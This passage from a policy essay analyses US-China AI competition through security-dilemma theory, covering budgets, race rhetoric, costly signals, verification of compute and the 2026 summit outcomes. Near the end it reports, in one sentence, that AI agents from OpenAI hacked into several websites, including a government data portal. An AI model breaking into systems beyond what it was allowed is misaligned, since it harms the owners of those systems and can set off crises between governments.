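Economic motives can still start a security dilemma, as Beijing's alarm over Mythos showed. Much of the technology exists for commercial reasons, but those reasons don't explain how a government will respond once a rival has it.

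### An arms race without an arms budget

Scharre objects to the term "arms race". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more countries increase their military spending abnormally fast because they are competing. Spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and by more than 10 per cent in an arms race. The US military spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the defence budget.

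In October 2025 Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the share was about 1 per cent, which he called "not even a priority". He added that the American armed forces were at least five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, so American laboratories' lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese ones made no military difference. He expected adoption to be fastest in cyberwarfare, where China has most reason to worry about that lead.

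In its next budget request, however, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for a little-known office that tests drones and other autonomous systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That was about 240 times the $225.9 million the office had received the year before. The whole request was $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent above the current budget and far beyond Wallace's threshold.

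Much of the drone money would not go to AI. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* breaks down a nearly identical sum of $53.6 billion:

- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems
- $14.4 billion for defences against drones
- $13.5 billion for logistics
- $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, in which machines work together
- $4.3 billion for staff and support systems

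The administration also wanted $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Together, that and the money for collaborative autonomy make up about 3.4 per cent of the request. This is not strictly comparable with the 2020 figure, but it suggests the share would have risen several times over.

Congress has not agreed to most of it. The Senate's spending bill adds only $3 billion for the drone office, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The White House had hoped to get most of the rest through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*, in Defense Daily, reports that White House budget director Russell Vought acknowledged in early December that this route was probably closed, though he still hoped to reach $1.5 trillion by other means. Wallace's definition also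 requires an abnormal rise on the other side, and an American budget doesn't show whether Chinese spending has risen.

So Scharre was still right about actual spending, but no longer about what the Pentagon wanted to spend. Either way, his argument does little to weaken the claim about AI. Wallace's definition covers only countries with roughly comparable capabilities, which excludes a follower that is far behind. A security dilemma has no such limit, and Scharre thinks it describes military competition in AI much more accurately.

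Scharre worries mainly about speed. If one country lets machines make decisions in combat because they react faster than people, its rival may feel forced to do the same, and both could lose control of a war. This can happen even if neither spends an unusual amount. Fear of a rival's research has had such effects before. Germany developed and used chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas, and both sides suffered more without either gaining a great advantage.

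### Talk that makes the race

Talk of a race may also help create one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the language of racing could lead developers to neglect safety and raise the risk of conflict, in addition to the dangers of an actual race.

A Transformer article, based largely on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, collects examples of companies that had something to gain from talk of a race with China. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on AI safety testing claimed that it would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than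 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules.

*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how American companies' warnings to Washington about the AI race could also affect China, the follower. If Chinese leaders come to believe that whoever is behind in AI will be permanently subjugated, they have reason either to catch up or to stop everyone's progress, for example by disrupting the supply of chips from Taiwan. Either response would then seem to confirm the original warning.

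Some evidence supports this. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

But a company can profit from a warning that is true. Companies have also used the language of winning to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites competition with China to argue for tighter chip controls, and Nvidia cites it to argue for selling more chips. This suggests that companies often use such language to justify positions they already hold for other reasons.

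Ó hÉigeartaigh's two arguments also conflict somewhat. If talk of a race to AGI creates one, eight years of it should have led to more in Chinese plans than a cautious phrase in March 2026. The effect is easier to see in Washington, where fear of Chinese AGI helped produce the chip controls. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the race to AGI is real but is between American companies.

Rhetoric is best understood as one source of a sense of vulnerability, because it can make a follower feel more exposed than it is, as Soviet boasting once did to the United States. But when Chen Yixin warned about American AI in September, he pointed to two particular models, so by then Beijing had evidence beyond speeches.

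### Afraid and ambitious at once

Glaser thinks Russia and China are both probably mixed states, driven by both ambition and fear. In his view, Russia wanted Ukraine before NATO moved towards admitting it. The prospect of NATO expansion then made Russia feel less secure, which made acting on that ambition more urgent and an invasion more likely.

Fear can also produce ambition. A government that has felt vulnerable for years may decide that only superiority will make it safe, and it may keep seeking superiority out of habit after the danger has passed.

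Mixed motives make a rival's behaviour easy to misread. Suppose China would spend 40 units on AI for growth and influence if it felt perfectly safe, but spends 100 because it feels unsafe. An American policy that removed half of China's fear would cut its spending to 70 units. Officials in Washington who expected a frightened rival to stop would see China still spending heavily and might conclude that it had been greedy all along, even though the policy had worked.

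Mixed states are also harder to manage. Restraint alone may tempt one to take advantage, while a stronger deterrent makes it less secure and so harder to deter. Glaser considers NATO's slow approach to Ukraine the worst of both worlds, because it may have frightened Russia without protecting Ukraine. American chip policy runs a similar risk, because controls that Washington repeatedly tightens and loosens may look like containment to Beijing without holding China back for long.

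### If the leader slowed down

The explanations make different predictions about what a follower would do if the leader slowed down in a way that the follower could see.

| What drives the follower | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **Fear** | Uses the time to reduce its exposure | Eases off once it feels safe, even if it is still behind |
| **A wish to dominate** | Speeds up to overtake | Keeps going after it has caught up |
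| **Profit** | Goes after the leader's customers | Builds as long as customers pay |
| **Imitation** | Slows down, because it has less to copy | Stays close behind |
| **Talk of a race** | Depends on whether the talk changes too | Eases off if its leaders stop believing in a single winner |

Scharre's objection is about terminology and makes no prediction of its own.

If the leader paused, it would be most likely to misread the follower's response in the first few months. A frightened follower and an ambitious one might both speed up, since each would see a chance to close the gap. A follower that was imitating the leader would slow down, and could be mistaken for one that the pause had reassured. To tell these followers apart, the leader would need to know where the follower was putting its staff and computing power, as well as how good its new models were.

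Nobody has tested how China would respond to an American slowdown. The pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI were short, and other American developers carried on. The American government has tried to slow China down, but it has not slowed its own side. Amodei's plan relies on the American lead to make a slowdown possible, but Bauschard warns that an overwhelming lead might make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. China could then act before the promised slowdown began.

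## How unequal rivals could reassure each other

If fear drives the follower, the leader should be able to slow the race by showing that it means no harm. Promises alone will not show this, because a greedy leader would make the same ones. Andrew Kydd argued that a state can earn trust through costly signals, acts that a security seeker would risk but a greedy actor would not. One of his examples was Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million troops. A Soviet leader who still hoped to dominate Europe would have wanted to keep those troops.

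Suppose that winning the follower's trust is worth 3 to the leader, whatever its motives. A security seeker values a set of cyberweapons at 1, while a greedy leader values them at 5 because it plans to use them. Only the security seeker would give them up to win the follower's trust, so the follower can tell which kind of leader it faces. If a greedy leader valued them at less than 3, both kinds would give them up and the follower would learn nothing.

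### Who can afford the first step

A front-runner with a wide margin of safety can risk making the first move to reassure its rivals. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more leeway to approve talks on AI.

But a wide margin also means that a greedy leader loses less by making the gesture. If the margin halves both values in the example, to 0.5 and 2.5, a greedy leader would give up the weapons too. A leader that is far ahead therefore has to sacrifice more before the follower should believe it. If a follower's exposure instead raises the values to 4 and 20, even a follower that only wants security would lose too much by making the gesture, and the leader may take its refusal for greed.

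The leader may also believe that its lead keeps it safe. After the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A freeze on AI development would suit the leader better than the follower. If the leader's capability is 100 and the follower's is 60, a freeze keeps the gap at 40. A common ceiling of 110 would let the follower catch up, which would end the leader's advantage.

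Followers have sometimes agreed to stay behind when the deal also made being behind less dangerous. In the naval treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to keep three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each kept. In return, those two countries promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made their larger fleets less of a threat to Japan. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. An AI equivalent might combine a limit on frontier models with early warning of software flaws.

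### Inspection reassures one side and exposes the other

Fear of cheating alone may not explain why states seldom limit their arms. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A workable deal has to reveal enough to deter cheating without giving the inspecting state too large a military advantage.

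In their model, one state promises not to arm and another watches it. Suppose a secret arms project costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ in each period. Success reveals the cheating, but the new arms are worth *G* more to the cheat than the punishment it would otherwise face. If the project has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability τ. The cheat then loses *S*, the largest reward that the watching state can offer for compliance. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the promise holds when

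[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

If λ is 0.1, *k* is 1, *S* is 30 and *G* is 100, the watching state must have at least a 22 per cent chance of detecting an unfinished project in each period. If the new capability would remove more of a follower's exposure, raising *G* to 200, the required chance rises to 59 per cent. An exposed follower may therefore need closer inspection, although it also has more to lose if inspectors find its weak points.

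After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other governments could not be sure that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, and this uncertainty contributed to the 2003 war.

China's government also fears losing power. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) want the United States to reassure Beijing that it does not intend to undermine the government's authority. Otherwise, Beijing could see even a careful inspection scheme as a way for American spies to get in.

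Strong states resist inspection too. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections to confirm that Germany remained inferior. The most successful agreements of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help.

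### What counting chips can show

Computing power is the part of AI that most resembles a countable weapon. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Brundage notes that a chip can perform only a finite number of calculations per second, and that a few companies make most of the advanced chips. Governments could therefore estimate how much compute a country has and ask it to account for its use. Brundage calls the unexplained remainder "dark compute". The aim would be to shrink it to an acceptable level.

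The share of its compute that a country would have to account for depends on how much it has in total. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 20 units of compute. To rule out a secret run, a follower with 100 units would have to account for more than 80 per cent of them, and a leader with 1,000 units for more than 98 per cent. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 5 units, the figures rise to 95 and 99.5 per cent. An equal percentage for both countries would leave the leader much more room to cheat, so a fair deal would have to demand stricter accounting from the leader.

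Several things would remain hard to verify:

- **Who controls the chips.** A company can run its models in a data centre in another country.
- **What the chips are doing.** Brundage doubts that outside signs alone could show this.
- **Which algorithms developers have.** No count of chips would reveal a better algorithm.
- **Smaller systems.** Brundage thinks inspectors could check frontier systems but not the huge number of lesser ones.

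Brundage sees some hope in verifying how chips are used by combining checks on hardware and software. He cites a 2025 Oxford report on verification by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and others, including himself. Special hardware might confirm that an AI system had stayed within agreed limits without revealing how the system works. Such methods still need much research. Brundage and Werner suggest copying the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites before their governments relied on the method.

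Export controls that preserve the American lead could weaken the best available means of checking a deal. Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it is trying to build its own. Brundage warns that a separate Chinese supply chain could be harder to track and would give the two countries less reason to negotiate.

Brundage also proposes making access to advanced chips conditional on compliance, with remote off-switches for countries that break the rules. A follower that already fears dependence on the leader is unlikely to want chips that the leader can turn off.

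### What each proposal asks of the leader

Members of the AI cartel that Vaynman and Volpe describe could make military AI recognisable by requiring military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or stay on isolated networks. They would also require anyone they supply with military AI to meet these standards.

Rockets provide a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and left the space rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell the two apart.

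The cartel would help least where China feels most exposed, because a general-purpose model such as Mythos can look for flaws in a rival's power grid without being marked as a military system. If China were not a member, the cartel's harsher conditions for outsiders would look like containment.

Mueller, in the same collection, offers rules of thumb that could apply to any deal. Reputations change slowly, and rivals notice whatever confirms their suspicions, so restraint may earn the leader little credit at first. Making oneself vulnerable reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could inflict serious punishment. Rewards work best when they continue for as long as both sides behave well.

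These rules conflict with other ways of staying safe. A leader that shares technology eases suspicion but may strengthen its rival. It also cannot fully protect its data centres if it leaves them open to attack to reassure that rival. Mueller thinks better methods of tracing cyberattacks are clearly desirable, because they make a country safer without giving it a new weapon. But a follower that relies on secret sabotage as a last resort might not welcome even those methods.

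The AI Futures Project, a research group for which Lifland writes, proposes a much larger gesture. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate a joint slowdown with China. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The group expects safe superintelligence to require many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead could provide. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down.

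A pause would set back a leader that wanted to dominate, but such a leader might still pause if it feared losing control of its AI. China would therefore learn more about American fear of the technology than about American intentions towards China. That could still help, because a rival that fears the technology has its own reason to keep a bargain. But the threat to slow China down if talks fail could make the pause look like an ultimatum.

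In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue for narrower cooperation. Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing fears that it would leave China further behind. The two countries can still work together to contain AI-related cyber incidents before these spread through third countries and shared software, without trusting each other or slowing their own work. The weakness is that everyone benefits when a country reports a failure, but that country bears the burden and may show attackers where it is vulnerable.

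| Proposal | What the leader gives up | What the follower gains | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI cartel** | Freedom to pass off military AI as civilian | A clearer view of which systems are military | Audits could find unmarked military systems, but might miss secret military use of a civilian model |
| **Mueller's reassurance** | Some secrecy, technology or protection | Continuing benefits, or a way to punish the leader | The benefits stop, or the leader protects what it had agreed to leave open |
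| **Pause, then negotiation** | Part of its lead | Time to become less exposed | Unexplained use of large data centres, leaks from staff or a sudden jump in capability |
| **Safety cooperation without slowing** | Sole knowledge of some flaws and incidents | Earlier repairs and fewer false alarms | The other side discovers an incident that nobody reported |

Brundage and Werner suggest that the American government pay to patch open-source software on a large scale. This looks like the best place to start. The patches would make Chinese users safer too, even if every negotiation failed. A less vulnerable China would also need less trust before agreeing to anything more ambitious. The patches would not prove American goodwill, though, because the United States would also benefit from them.

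### What US-China talks had produced by December 2026

In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that people must keep control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said the two had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, according to DawatMedia24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held the first session in September as part of trade talks.

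Later that month in Washington, the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the name "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement still called it AI.

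The value of the channel depends on details that the September statements omitted, such as what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack if AI agents broke into sensitive infrastructure. Such a break-in is plausible, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal.

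On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

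China's account was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the presidents also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for strategic stability, but the Chinese summary left out chips. Press coverage up to early December contained no mention of a separate November session of the AI dialogue or a working incident channel.

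None of these promises is a costly signal, because a greedy government could also agree to hold talks, open a hotline and endorse a principle that nobody monitors. The chip restrictions, by contrast, hurt Chinese companies, and Mueller expects a rival to believe actions over words. The incident channel could still help correct a dangerous mistake between governments that do not trust each other.

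American politics adds another uncertainty. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and an analyst quoted by CNA thinks Trump now has less room to deliver what he promised. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political change can help arms control, because rivals that had relied on informal understandings may protect themselves with a formal but lightly monitored agreement. The unwritten understanding from Shenzhen could develop into such an agreement, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. However, Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.
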